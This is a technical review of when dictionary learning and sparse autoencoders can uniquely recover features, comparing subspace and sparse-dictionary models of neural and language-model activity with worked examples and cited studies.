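Let x = Bz, where the dictionary B has more columns than rows and at most k entries of z are nonzero. If every 2k columns of B are linearly independent, which is called the spark condition, x determines z. Suppose that z and z′ are both k-sparse and give the same x. Then B(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries. Those entries multiply linearly independent columns, so they must all be zero, and z = z′. When B has at least 2k columns, the spark condition can hold only if x has at least 2k dimensions.

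The dictionary itself is harder to identify. If k = 1, every data point lies on a line through the origin along one of the directions, so a single point on each line is enough to identify that direction. If k = 2, every data point lies in a plane spanned by two directions. Enough points determine the planes, and two planes that share a direction intersect along it.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) turned this idea into a theorem in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. According to Hillar and Sommer's (2011) summary in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, the data must include at least k + 1 points for every possible combination of k directions, and points from different combinations must not line up by accident. The theorem also requires the alternative dictionary and its codes to meet similar conditions. Hillar and Sommer removed that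 requirement, so their result rules out any other dictionary of the same size whose codes are k-sparse.

These theorems assume enormous amounts of data. With 100 directions and three active at a time, there are 161,700 combinations, so k + 1 = 4 points for each makes 646,800 points. With 16,384 directions and 32 active, which would be modest for a sparse autoencoder, there are about 10⁹⁹ combinations. The theorems show that this much data is sufficient, not that it is necessary, and Hillar and Sommer note that much less seems to be enough in experiments.

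Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that the data need not include every combination of directions. For each direction, the combinations that contain it must share no other direction. This condition fails when two features always occur together. Every data point that contains them then lies in the plane spanned by their directions or in a larger subspace that contains that plane, so any two directions in the plane fit equally well and the rotation ambiguity returns for that pair.

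The dictionary's size must be limited, because otherwise every data point can have its own direction. This happened in the autoencoder with four hidden units, which gave each stimulus-decision condition its own unit. Researchers rarely know the true number of features, but Garfinkle and Hillar prove that a dictionary that is somewhat too large still contains some of the true directions. In the designs most favourable to recovery, each extra direction in the dictionary means that one fewer true direction is guaranteed to be recovered.

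### Search, noise and wrong assumptions

A uniqueness theorem shows that only one factorization fits the data and satisfies the assumption, but finding it is a separate problem. Alternating least squares can stop at a poor TCA solution even when Kruskal's condition holds. Exact nonnegative factorization is computationally intractable in general, although *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) gives an efficient algorithm for separable data. Hillar and Sommer do not establish when dictionary learning converges. Checking the spark condition is also intractable for large dictionaries.

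ICA can also miss a unique solution if it maximises the wrong statistic. The signals s and d have zero skewness, and so does every rotation of them. An ICA program that maximises skewness, like the calcium imaging code, therefore can't find them, even though Comon's theorem guarantees that they are unique.

A unique factorization can still be sensitive to noise, to varying degrees. In the two-trial example, Kruskal's condition holds whether the growth factors are 2 and 1 or 2 and 1.9. If measurement error changes the top-right entry of M by 0.0375, growth factors of 2 and 1 move the second loading only from (1, 3) to about (1, 3.4). With growth factors of 2 and 1.9, the same error moves it to (0, 1), so the first neuron drops out of the component entirely.

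Laurberg and colleagues prove that if a nonnegative factorization is unique, sufficiently small noise causes only small errors, but their theorem gives no rate. For dictionaries, Garfinkle and Hillar prove that the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to the noise, as long as the noise stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, two true directions can merge into their average.

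The assumption can also be false. If TCA needs many components, that can reveal that time courses aren't fixed, but ICA's output has no comparable sign that the signals aren't independent. If the brain's real signals were s + d and s − d, ICA would still return s and d, and testing them for independence wouldn't expose the error, because they are independent.

### From linear features to sparse codes

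Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine uniqueness results into an argument that sparse coding can recover the features that a neural network represents. Their preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), sets out the steps in detail:

1. Features z, such as the presence of an elephant, produce an input through an unknown nonlinear function, and the network turns the input into activity y. A 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues shows that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify inputs ends up with activity that is a linear function of the features, y = Φz.
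2. If few features are active at once, sparse coding can recover z from y, even when there are more features than dimensions. The number of dimensions must exceed K log(N/K) times a constant, where N is the number of features and K the number active. For a million features with 100 active, K log(N/K) is about 900.
3. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so researchers judge the result by how interpretable its components are to people.

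The second step relies on compressed sensing, which assumes that Φ is known. Researchers also have to learn Φ, so they need Hillar and Sommer's dictionary theorems, which hold only if the data meet certain conditions.

Real networks meet only some of the premises:

| Premise | Step | Status in real networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training reaches the global minimum of the loss | 1 | Nobody can confirm this for a large network |
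| As many dimensions as features | 1 | False if there is superposition |
| Features are dense and lie on a sphere | 1 | In conflict with the sparsity that step 2 needs |
| Activity is the sum of the features' directions | 2 | Roughly true in a few tests |
| Few features are active at once | 2 | Plausible, but hard to measure without knowing the features |
| The algorithm finds the best sparse code | 2 | False for standard sparse autoencoders |

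The most serious gap is between the first two steps. The linearity theorem assumes as many dimensions as features, but sparse coding is needed because there are fewer dimensions than features. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that activity in superposition is linear in the features, and the evidence for that claim is experimental. In one experiment, Klindt and colleagues added an image network's responses to a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum resembled its response to a picture of both. Ten further examples gave similar results. These results are encouraging, but a handful of image pairs is a small sample of what a network represents.

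The last row of the table concerns the autoencoder's simple encoder. Some of the same researchers had earlier proved that such an encoder can't always recover the best sparse code, and found that more complex encoders recover codes better. Klindt and colleagues suggest that this weakness may explain why sparse autoencoders don't always learn the same features. Data with too few combinations of features would also cause this inconsistency, and a better encoder would not fix it.

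The third step assumes that true features are more interpretable than mixtures of them. In one test, people try to find the word that doesn't belong in a list, such as "elephant" among numbers. Klindt and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's accuracy was 57% for ordinary word representations and 71% for sparse ones. But the right answer can depend on context. In the list "apple, orange, android", the odd one out is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

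We can't always choose between rival axes by interpretability either. In the running example, s + d is nonzero only when the decision matches the stimulus, and s − d is nonzero only when it doesn't. An experimenter could reasonably read s + d as a signal for correct trials and s − d as a signal for errors, and find both as meaningful as stimulus and decision.

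## Low-dimensional subspaces and overcomplete sparse dictionaries

Klindt and colleagues had to combine a theorem that requires as many dimensions as features with a method designed for more features than dimensions. The mismatch comes from two different models of what a feature is.

Most of the demixing methods described so far are based on the subspace model, in which a feature is a task variable such as the stimulus or the decision. Each variable has its own subspace of one or a few dimensions. Together the subspaces have fewer dimensions than there are neurons, so all the variables can be active at once without interfering.

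In the dictionary model, which underlies superposition and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a feature is a single direction. Features outnumber dimensions, but only a few are active at a time.

### From photographs to language models

The dictionary model grew out of research on vision. Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges of a particular position, orientation and scale. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), they modelled patches of photographs as weighted sums of small images, called basis functions, and looked for functions that reconstruct the patches well with most weights near zero. PCA had failed to explain these cells because its components spread across the whole patch.

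They first tried the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components, and it recovered the components even when they overlapped. They then trained 192 functions on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes. After about 400,000 presentations, nearly all the functions had become small, oriented patterns like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. The 192 functions were fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch, but filtering had removed much of the fine detail, so the code was probably still overcomplete.

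Olshausen and Field (1997) point out in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* that when basis functions overlap, a sparse code uses only the ones needed to represent the image, so the weight of each function depends on which others are in use. A unit's response is therefore not a weighted sum of the pixels, which may explain the weak nonlinearity of real simple cells.

In this theory the neurons are the sparse code and the image is the mixture. In work on language models, the activity of the network's units is instead the mixture, and the sparse code exists only in the autoencoder. Researchers call the autoencoder's hidden units latents to distinguish them from the features they hope to find.

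Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review the later history of SAEs in *Position*. In 2023, SAEs trained on a small language model produced latents with simple descriptions, such as "Arabic text". Within a year, researchers had applied the method to large models, and Anthropic had used one direction to make a chatbot mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. Two evaluations in 2025 were discouraging. In one, classifiers that used SAE codes did no better across 113 text classification tasks than classifiers that used the original activity. In the other, prompting was better than SAEs at steering a model towards a chosen concept. In response, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority.

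Peng and colleagues point out that both evaluations began with a concept the researcher already had. They argue that SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody specified, such as what makes people click on a headline. Neuroscience has the same division between regression on labels and unsupervised methods.

### Three test cases

Three made-up populations show where each model works. The table compares PCA, methods that use labels, and an SAE with plenty of latents.

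| Population | PCA | Regression or demixed PCA | Large SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 variables, always active, 100 neurons | Right subspace, arbitrary axes | All five variables | Latents for combinations of values |
| 1,000 variables, rarely active, 100 neurons | Mixtures | Loadings of labelled variables, poor readouts | Potentially all the variables |
| One circular variable | The plane of the circle | The plane, given suitable labels | Latents for short arcs |

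If five variables are each +1 or −1, independently of the others, and have perpendicular loadings of length 1, regression on labels recovers all five exactly. ICA can recover them without labels because they are independent and not Gaussian.

An SAE has nonnegative codes, so it needs ten latents to represent the five variables separately, one for each sign of each variable. Five are active at a time, and the code sums to 5. The variables produce only 32 possible patterns of activity, each of length √5, so an SAE with 32 latents can give every pattern its own latent. The code then sums to √5 ≈ 2.24, which is the smallest sparsity penalty possible for an exact reconstruction, but none of these latents represents a single variable.

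Continuous variables make the problem worse. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat variables that vary together in this way as a single feature with d dimensions. Suppose that at most k latents may be active for the feature, with k smaller than d. If its values fill out some region of directions, then reconstructing activity of size t to within an error ε takes at least

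C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C doesn't depend on the error. For five dimensions and one active latent, making the error ten times smaller multiplies this minimum by 10,000. With two active latents it multiplies by about 32. Once five can be active, five directions are enough. An SAE for a language model typically allows dozens of active latents, but all the features in a text have to share them.

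**A thousand variables.** Let each variable have a random direction in the space of 100 neurons, and let three be active at a time with strength 1. If B holds the loadings, with 100 rows and 1,000 columns, a set of linear readouts A separates the variables perfectly only if

AB = I

where I is the identity matrix with 1,000 rows. But AB passes through 100 neurons, so its rank is at most 100, while the rank of I is 1,000. The closest matrix of rank 100 still has a summed squared error of 900. If the variables are uncorrelated and equally variable, linear readouts therefore explain at most 10% of their variance on average.

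Sparsity doesn't change that limit, which depends only on variances and correlations, but it makes it possible to tell active variables from inactive ones with a threshold. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a cosine of about 0 ± 0.1, so projecting the activity onto a variable's own direction gives about 1 ± 0.14 if the variable is active and 0 ± 0.17 if it isn't. Applying a threshold of 0.65 to all 1,000 variables gives about one mistake in every ten patterns of activity.

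If all 1,000 variables were active at +1 or −1, the interference would have a standard deviation of 3.2 around a signal of size 1, and the threshold would be useless. If their strengths could take any value, even a nonlinear method could not recover them, because infinitely many combinations of 1,000 strengths produce the same 100 firing rates.

In the sparse case, regression can find the loadings of a labelled variable but not those of the other 999, and demixed PCA would need data for every combination of the variables. Dictionary learning can find all the directions if the data contain combinations as varied as the uniqueness theorems require.

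Suppose a circular variable, the direction θ of a movement, produces activity cos θ along one axis and sin θ along a perpendicular axis. This one variable takes up two dimensions and is always active. Regression on θ itself does badly because 1° and 359° are far apart as numbers but produce nearly the same activity. Regression on cos θ and sin θ recovers the plane, as does demixed PCA if the experimenter divides the directions into bins.

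An SAE can cover the circle with n evenly spaced latents and reconstruct each point from the two nearest. The sum of the latent activations, averaged over the circle, is then tan(π/n)/(π/n).

| Latents on the circle | Average sum of the code |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

Reconstruction is perfect in every row, so the extra latents only reduce the penalty. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, saw the same effect when they trained SAEs on points from a circle. As the SAEs used more latents, each latent covered a shorter arc, and the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

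They worry that common curved features could use up latents that an SAE needs for rarer features. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, curved features take a growing share of the dictionary. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

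A plain circle is probably harmless. The excess in the table shrinks as 1/n², so β = 2, whereas the simulation used α = 0.5. By the same rough calculation, a D-dimensional surface has β of about 2/D, so it would need more than four dimensions to be a problem at that α. Michaud and colleagues also found that SAEs stopped adding useful latents early when the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. They leave open which regime real models are in.

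### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several specific latents in a larger SAE, such as "algebra" and "geometry", replace one broad latent in a smaller SAE, such as "mathematics". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports a simple case in which an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model has separate latents for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a lowercase l. Such splits are fairly harmless because the pieces are easy to find and together cover the concept.

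Absorption is harder to notice. It can occur when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". Suppose these features have perpendicular unit directions p (starts with S) and c (short). With one latent per feature, the word "short" activates both latents, and their activations sum to 2. The SAE can instead give the second latent the direction (p + c)/√2 and switch the first one off for this word. The reconstruction is still exact, but the activations sum to 1.41. The first latent now detects words that start with S, except "short".

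Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent. When one feature appeared only if another was present, absorption occurred, but the other two features were unaffected. The recovery of the independent features is weak evidence for the dictionary model, because the feature directions were perpendicular and there were far fewer features than dimensions.

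An SAE for another layer of Gemma 2 2B contained a real example. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word did. To check that the second latent carried the spelling information, Chanin and colleagues set it to zero and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the right first letter. The effect was large, but it disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent before setting it to zero. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds made by others, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones.

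Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missed cases more generally. They had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent activated on them. Of 1,347 latents that scored well on interpretability, only 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts. However, they could evaluate only about a fifth of the latents they sampled, and their filter may have favoured simple ones. Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs.

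### No single right dictionary

Splitting would matter less if SAEs converged on one set of units as they grew. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for the small language model GPT-2 by moving latents from one SAE into another.

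Some latents from a larger SAE improved a smaller SAE's reconstruction when added to it, so they captured information the smaller one had missed. Others worsened reconstruction unless they replaced similar latents, so they captured information the smaller SAE already covered. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once. For example, with three colours and three shapes, six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active.

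To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of another SAE. The second SAE represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 units. For example, it represented the direction for Albert Einstein as a mixture of units for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other concepts. Given descriptions of the units that made up a latent, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

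This is good evidence that the directions share structure, but weaker evidence that the latents are compounds. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. A network could also represent Einstein as a single concept and still place its direction near those of related concepts. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

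### Curved features in real models

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curved feature. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the feature's subspace and is active for all of the feature's values. In shattering, different latents cover different regions of the feature. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active together, and no small group accounts for the feature.

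The synthetic data contained 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions, with about four shapes present at a time. The SAE captured the shapes best when it allowed about four active latents per data point. The shapes broke up with fewer active latents and became diluted with many more.

They then trained five types of SAE on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B model and studied how the SAEs represented concepts with a natural order, such as years, temperatures and colours. In every case the SAEs needed far more latents than the concept had dimensions, which points to dilution. Most SAEs represented years with some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which became active every ten years. Bhalla and colleagues compare these latents to neurons with overlapping preferences. The comparison is apt but somewhat discouraging, because demixing began as an attempt to interpret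 populations of such neurons.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that making SAEs wider reduced their error more slowly in the layers where the activity was most curved. Curvature could have this effect because a few active latents span a flat subspace, which moves farther from a curved surface with distance from the point of contact. The finding is a correlation across layers, and other geometric properties varied along with curvature.

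Not every ring represents a continuous variable, however. In several language models, the activity for the seven days of the week lies on a circle in calendar order. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the points between the days are meaningful. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, they moved the activity around the circle in equal steps at an early layer and measured the effect on later layers. The later layers changed little when a step was near a day and a lot when it was between days.

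Points between two days on the circle don't seem to represent times of day, such as Monday evening, because 99.8% of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the circle. Moving the activity halfway to the next day shifted the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a separate early–late direction shifted it by one to two hours. Sentences that hedged between two days moved the activity towards the centre of the circle and mostly kept it in line with one of the two days, so they didn't fill the gaps either.

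The seven day directions fit the dictionary model well even though they share a plane, because only one is active at a time, with a strength that reflects confidence. An SAE with one latent per day would then describe them well, and Michaud and colleagues' result on varying distances from the centre suggests that it might not split the days much further. But days are an easy case for this conclusion because they have seven separate names, which explain part of the step-like effect. Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a fairer test. Bhalla and colleagues did see smooth changes in word probabilities when they moved activity between days, but Gupta and colleagues attribute similar results to changes made close to the output, which affect the probabilities almost directly.

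### Combining the two models

The two models are compatible if features are subspaces and only a few subspaces are active at a time. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) motivates SAEs similarly, on the grounds that a single low-dimensional space does not suit data from several subspaces.

Dalili and Mahdavi built an SAE on this idea. It arranges its latents in groups, keeps the most active groups, and applies no sparsity penalty within a group, so it gains nothing by splitting a circle into arcs. On GPT-2, they compared a version with 4,096 groups of six latents to ordinary SAEs of the same width. A classifier using a single group could tell which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% using up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. Absorption in such families fell from 46% to 24%, though reconstruction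 was slightly worse.

Grouping also leaves some demixing to be done within each group. One group responded to at least four variables (days, months, years and seasons). If individual latents are not penalized, a group's axes can rotate freely, as they can within one part of demixed PCA.

### Simple tasks and oversized dictionaries

Evidence for low-dimensional subspaces in the brain comes mostly from simple laboratory tasks, and that simplicity may be why the activity looks low-dimensional. If a population follows the dictionary model with 1,000 features, but a task varies only five of them and keeps the rest at zero, the recording will lie in five dimensions and demixed PCA will work perfectly. Trial averaging also limits the dimension. The vibration task has 12 conditions, so the averages at any one moment span at most 11 dimensions after subtracting their mean, no matter how many neurons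 the experimenter records.

The motor cortex recordings of Amematsro and colleagues fit this suspicion, because activity spread over dozens of dimensions when the monkeys had to produce varied forces. But high dimensionality doesn't prove that the brain uses a sparse dictionary, since clipping firing rates at zero can also spread a few signals over many dimensions.

Sparse dictionaries can make the opposite error. An SAE with enough latents will split five variables into 32 combinations, or a circle into 24 arcs, so the number of latents doesn't tell us the number of features. Checking that the latents are interpretable doesn't solve this, because "blue square" is as easy to describe as "blue" and "square".

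Four kinds of data would help to separate the models:

- **More varied behaviour.** Researchers could record the same neurons during many unrelated tasks or during natural behaviour. Under the subspace model, the number of dimensions should level off as they add tasks. Under the dictionary model, it should keep rising towards the number of neurons.
- **More variables at once.** Under the dictionary model, reading one variable should get harder as others become active. With random directions in 100 neurons, the interference grows from 0.14 with three active variables to 0.54 with thirty. If every variable has its own separate subspace, a suitable readout has no such interference.
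- **Intermediate values.** Monkeys in the reaching task saw only eight targets, which would look like eight clusters even if the brain represented direction continuously. Testing many angles would show whether activity fills the gaps. Gupta and colleagues add that activity in the gaps must also affect behaviour as an intermediate value would.
- **Dictionaries of increasing size.** On low-dimensional data, extra latents can only subdivide or combine what smaller dictionaries already capture. If features are numerous, extra latents should keep adding information. Leask and colleagues found both kinds in GPT-2, so the informative measurement is how the balance between them changes with size.

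## Single neurons, learned directions and sparse dictionaries fitted to brain data

The neurons in a recording already provide a set of axes that requires no fitting. A learned dictionary of a brain area is therefore only worth having if its directions describe the activity better than the neurons do.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They collected a population's responses to many images and grouped them with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each response to the nearest of K centres. Each centre defines a direction, so K-means is an extreme form of dictionary learning in which exactly one direction is active for each response.

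The score for a direction was the average similarity among the five images that drove it most, as measured by a separate image-recognition network. This measure agreed only moderately with human judgments. On the task of guessing which of two images strongly activates a neuron, agreement was at most 0.71, where 0.5 is chance, and it was lower for neurons in later layers.

| System | Units | Images |
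|---|---|---|
| Early layer of an image-recognition network | 256 artificial neurons | Small photographs in ten categories |
| Monkey inferior temporal cortex | 449 recording sites | 1,379 faces and objects |
| Monkey face area | 159 neurons | 2,100 faces |
| Human visual cortex | fMRI voxels | 9,000–10,000 photographs per person |

In all four systems, the K-means directions were more interpretable than the single units. The result for the monkey face area is the most surprising, because Irina Higgins and colleagues argued in 2021, using the same recordings, that individual neurons encode separate, interpretable properties of faces. They compared the neurons with 400 artificial networks that tend to separate such properties. When Klindt and colleagues repeated the comparison, the K-means directions tended to match the networks better than the neurons did.

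However, directions also scored better than neurons in networks with random weights. An untrained network hasn't learned any features, so a higher score for directions is not by itself evidence of superposition. K-means probably has a built-in advantage, because similar images evoke similar responses in almost any network, so the images nearest a cluster centre tend to look alike. In brain recordings, a direction also averages the noise of many units, which could explain why the directions transferred between people and scanning sessions better than single voxels did.

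The score also can't distinguish a variable from a combination of variables. In the two-neuron example, K-means with four centres would get a perfect score by giving each condition its own direction, as the sparse autoencoder with four hidden units did.

### Dictionaries of recordings

In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) fitted several decompositions directly to the Natural Scenes Dataset, one brain region at a time, and compared them with single voxels. They built a list of about 1,300 visual concepts and used AI models to label which images showed each one. They counted a concept if it matched the images that most strongly activated at least one component, with a score above 0.5. The table gives the average count per person.

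| Method | Measured responses only | With predicted responses added |
|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42 | 86 |
| PCA | 20 | 78 |
| Nonnegative matrix factorization | 19 | 61 |
| ICA | 11 | 207 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 104 | 219 |

With measured responses alone, single voxels matched more concepts than any of the three older decompositions, and only the SAE matched more than single voxels. Part of the SAE's lead may come from the counting rule, which takes the best component for each concept and so favors methods with many components. But the rule also favors single voxels, since there are about 40,000 per person.

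The results in the right-hand column depend on another model's predictions. Each person saw about 10,000 images, and Wasserman and colleagues used a network to predict responses to about 120,000 more. ICA's increase from 11 concepts to 207 suggests that it had lacked clean data. But the predicted responses contain only what the network has learned about the brain, so these components partly describe the network. To guard against this, the researchers checked their interpretations on measured responses.

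Other researchers have fitted sparse dictionaries to signals over time. DUNL describes a recording as a sum of short waveforms, each occurring at only a few moments. According to the Kempner Institute's *Mechanistic Interpretability*, DUNL has identified distinct responses to odour pulses in the olfactory cortex and differences among dopamine signals across the striatum. A person usually still has to label the components, and the institute's researchers leave open whether these are the true ones. In *Sparse autoencoders for mechanistic insights on neural computation in naturalistic experiments*, Costa, Matias and colleagues (2025) studied dopamine signals in mice behaving naturally, without repeated trials to average.

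*A pipeline for interpretable neural latent discovery* introduces NLDisco, software that trains sparse encoder-decoder networks on neural recordings. NLDisco recovered the known features of a synthetic dataset, which is a useful check but easier than finding unknown features in a brain.

### Dictionaries of models that predict the brain

A sparse dictionary can also describe a network trained on neural recordings, and the dictionary's latents are then features of that network. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025) studied POYO+, a transformer trained on data from 256 mice to predict what a mouse sees and does from calcium imaging of its visual cortex. They trained an SAE with 192 latents on the 64-dimensional activity just before the model's output layer. The best version kept the 20 largest latents for each input and reconstructed the activity with an R² of 0.885.

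The main test used striped patterns that drifted in one of eight directions at one of five temporal frequencies. Passing the model's activity through the SAE lowered the model's accuracy on both properties from about 45% to just above 40%. Chance is 12.5% for direction and 20% for temporal frequency. The R² for predicting the mouse's running speed fell from about 0.57 to 0.52.

The SAE latents were clearly more selective than the model's original 64 units. The median latent responded strongly to 16 of the 40 combinations of direction and speed (40%), compared with 90% for the original units. That is still more than the five combinations (12.5%) that a latent responding to one direction at every speed would cover.

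Freeman and colleagues also set chosen latents to zero. Zeroing those tuned to one direction mainly impaired decoding of that direction. Zeroing latents associated with SST neurons, a type of inhibitory neuron, lowered the accuracy of identifying SST recordings from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not change the accuracy for VIP neurons, another inhibitory type. The drop was partial because some latents carried information about both types.

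These results are better evidence about POYO+ than about the mouse. The model's next layer reads direction and speed from this activity with a linear map, so training made both linearly readable. The selectivity maps also used the stimulus the model predicted rather than the one the mouse saw, and the model was wrong more than half the time. The information about cell type is more surprising because nobody trained the model to provide it.

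Research on language uses encoding models, which predict each voxel's response from numerical features of the words a person hears. Researchers infer the voxel's preferences from the regression weights. Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, argue that these weights are ambiguous when the features represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Suppose the concepts of time, space and number have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The three directions then add to zero, so a voxel activated by time has the same weights as one suppressed equally by space and number.

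Their Sparse Concept Encoding Model converts the word features into a larger set of sparse, nonnegative concepts, then predicts voxel responses from those concepts. In the example, a word about time now activates only the time concept, which excites the first voxel and leaves the second unchanged. On fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, the model predicted responses as well as the dense version and separated overlapping maps of time, space and number. The concepts came from the word features, so the method can only describe a voxel in terms that those features contain.

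Lepori and two coauthors (2026) used a similar approach with eight people listening to language, replacing a language model's activity with SAE features and adding a measure of how unexpected each word was. For vision, *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) matched SAE units from image models with individual voxels. The cosine similarity of their responses reached 0.76, but that is the highest value among a very large number of pairs.

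### The same features on different axes

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, examined how superposition affects comparisons between networks. Suppose one network gives each feature its own neuron, while another mixes three uncorrelated features equally in each neuron. The best match between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other then has a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent the same features.

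Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small simulated networks to store 64 sparse features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. Matching SAE latents instead of neurons raised the similarity between the networks for 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for 8, perhaps because the smallest networks had fewer features in common. In two full-sized image models trained from different random starts, SAE latents also matched better than neurons in three of the four layers tested.

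SAE latents also improved predictions of human voxels, by 13.9% for the image model ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. This comparison used linear regression, which can already undo any rotation of the axes, so the gain must come mainly from the SAE's nonlinear step. The researchers acknowledge that this step could be recovering features from superposition or building new ones, and they are uncertain whether brains use superposition at all.

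### Why neurons might already be good axes

If a brain area's axes were arbitrary, two animals could hold the same information in differently rotated forms, and a neuron in one would usually have no counterpart in the other. Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues argued in 2024 that brains and artificial networks have "privileged axes". According to Longon and colleagues' summary, neurons or voxels with similar tuning recur across individuals and across models. But shared axes need not be interpretable, because separate networks could also develop the same mixtures of variables. Demixed PCA did not find groups of specialised neurons in prefrontal cortex, which suggests that mixtures are common there.

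James Whittington and colleagues have proposed that neurons align with single variables because firing rates can't be negative and activity uses energy. Suppose two independent variables are exponentially distributed with mean 1, and two neurons each have a variance of 1. A neuron's energy is its average squared activity, which equals its variance plus its squared mean.

| Weights of the two neurons | Energy of each | Total |
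|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | 2.96 and 2.96 | 5.92 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 3 and 1 | 4 |

The last pair is a rotation of the first and has the same penalty, but its second neuron would sometimes need a negative firing rate. Among pairs with nonnegative weights, mixing always raises the mean activity and therefore the penalty.

### When neurons align with variables

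Zhou and Klindt (2026) turn this argument into a set of theorems in *Complete or Sparse*. In their setup, an input depends on n hidden variables z, and a network with m neurons learns to predict the input's label. The log-odds between any two labels are linear in z, and only n′ independent combinations of the variables affect them.

If m is at least n′, the network can match the label probabilities exactly. For any two labels y and y′, the log-odds then have two equal expressions:

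(w_y − w_y′)·z = (u_y − u_y′)·h(z)

Here h(z) is the network's activity, u contains its output weights, and w contains the true weights of the variables. Both sides are linear, so with enough pairs of labels, the part of the activity that affects the output must be a linear function of z. The other results need further premises:

| Case | Further premises | Best code |
|---|---|---|
| m < n′ | Mild technical conditions | Generally a nonlinear distortion of the variables |
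| m = n′ = n | Nonnegative variables and activity, lowest energy | One variable per neuron |
| m ≥ n′, with n larger than n′ | Few variables active at once, and the spark condition | A linear mixture that sparse coding can undo |

The last row partly closes the gap that Klindt and colleagues acknowledged between the linearity theorem and sparse coding. But the compression in the new theorem comes from the task, because the labels depend on only n′ combinations of the variables, and the network has enough neurons for all of them. Superposition usually means that the network has too few neurons, and in that case (m < n′) the best code is generally not linear. The theorems therefore don't show that a shortage of neurons produces a code that an SAE can undo.

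Mixed variables are easier to recover when the mixing weights are known, even in the favourable case. Zhou and Klindt simulated eight neurons that mixed 16 variables. With the weights known, sparse coding recovered the variables almost perfectly, while a linear readout explained about half their variance, as expected with half as many neurons as variables. Dictionary learning, which has to estimate the weights, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true variables when one was active at a time, and did worse with two or three.

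### Testing the premises

Researchers can check some of the premises directly, but most require knowing the hidden variables.

| Premise | Can researchers test it? |
|---|---|
| Activity is never negative | Yes, and it holds for firing rates |
| The network reaches the lowest possible loss | Only in simulations |
| The log-odds of the labels are linear in the variables | Only where researchers know both |
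| There are exactly as many neurons as variables | Not in a brain, but the number of labels sets a limit in a classifier |
| The code uses the least energy | Partly, by varying the penalty on weights in artificial networks |
| Within each class, the variables are independent and exponentially distributed, with the same total entropy in every class | Only with candidate variables |
| Few variables are active at once | Only with candidate variables |

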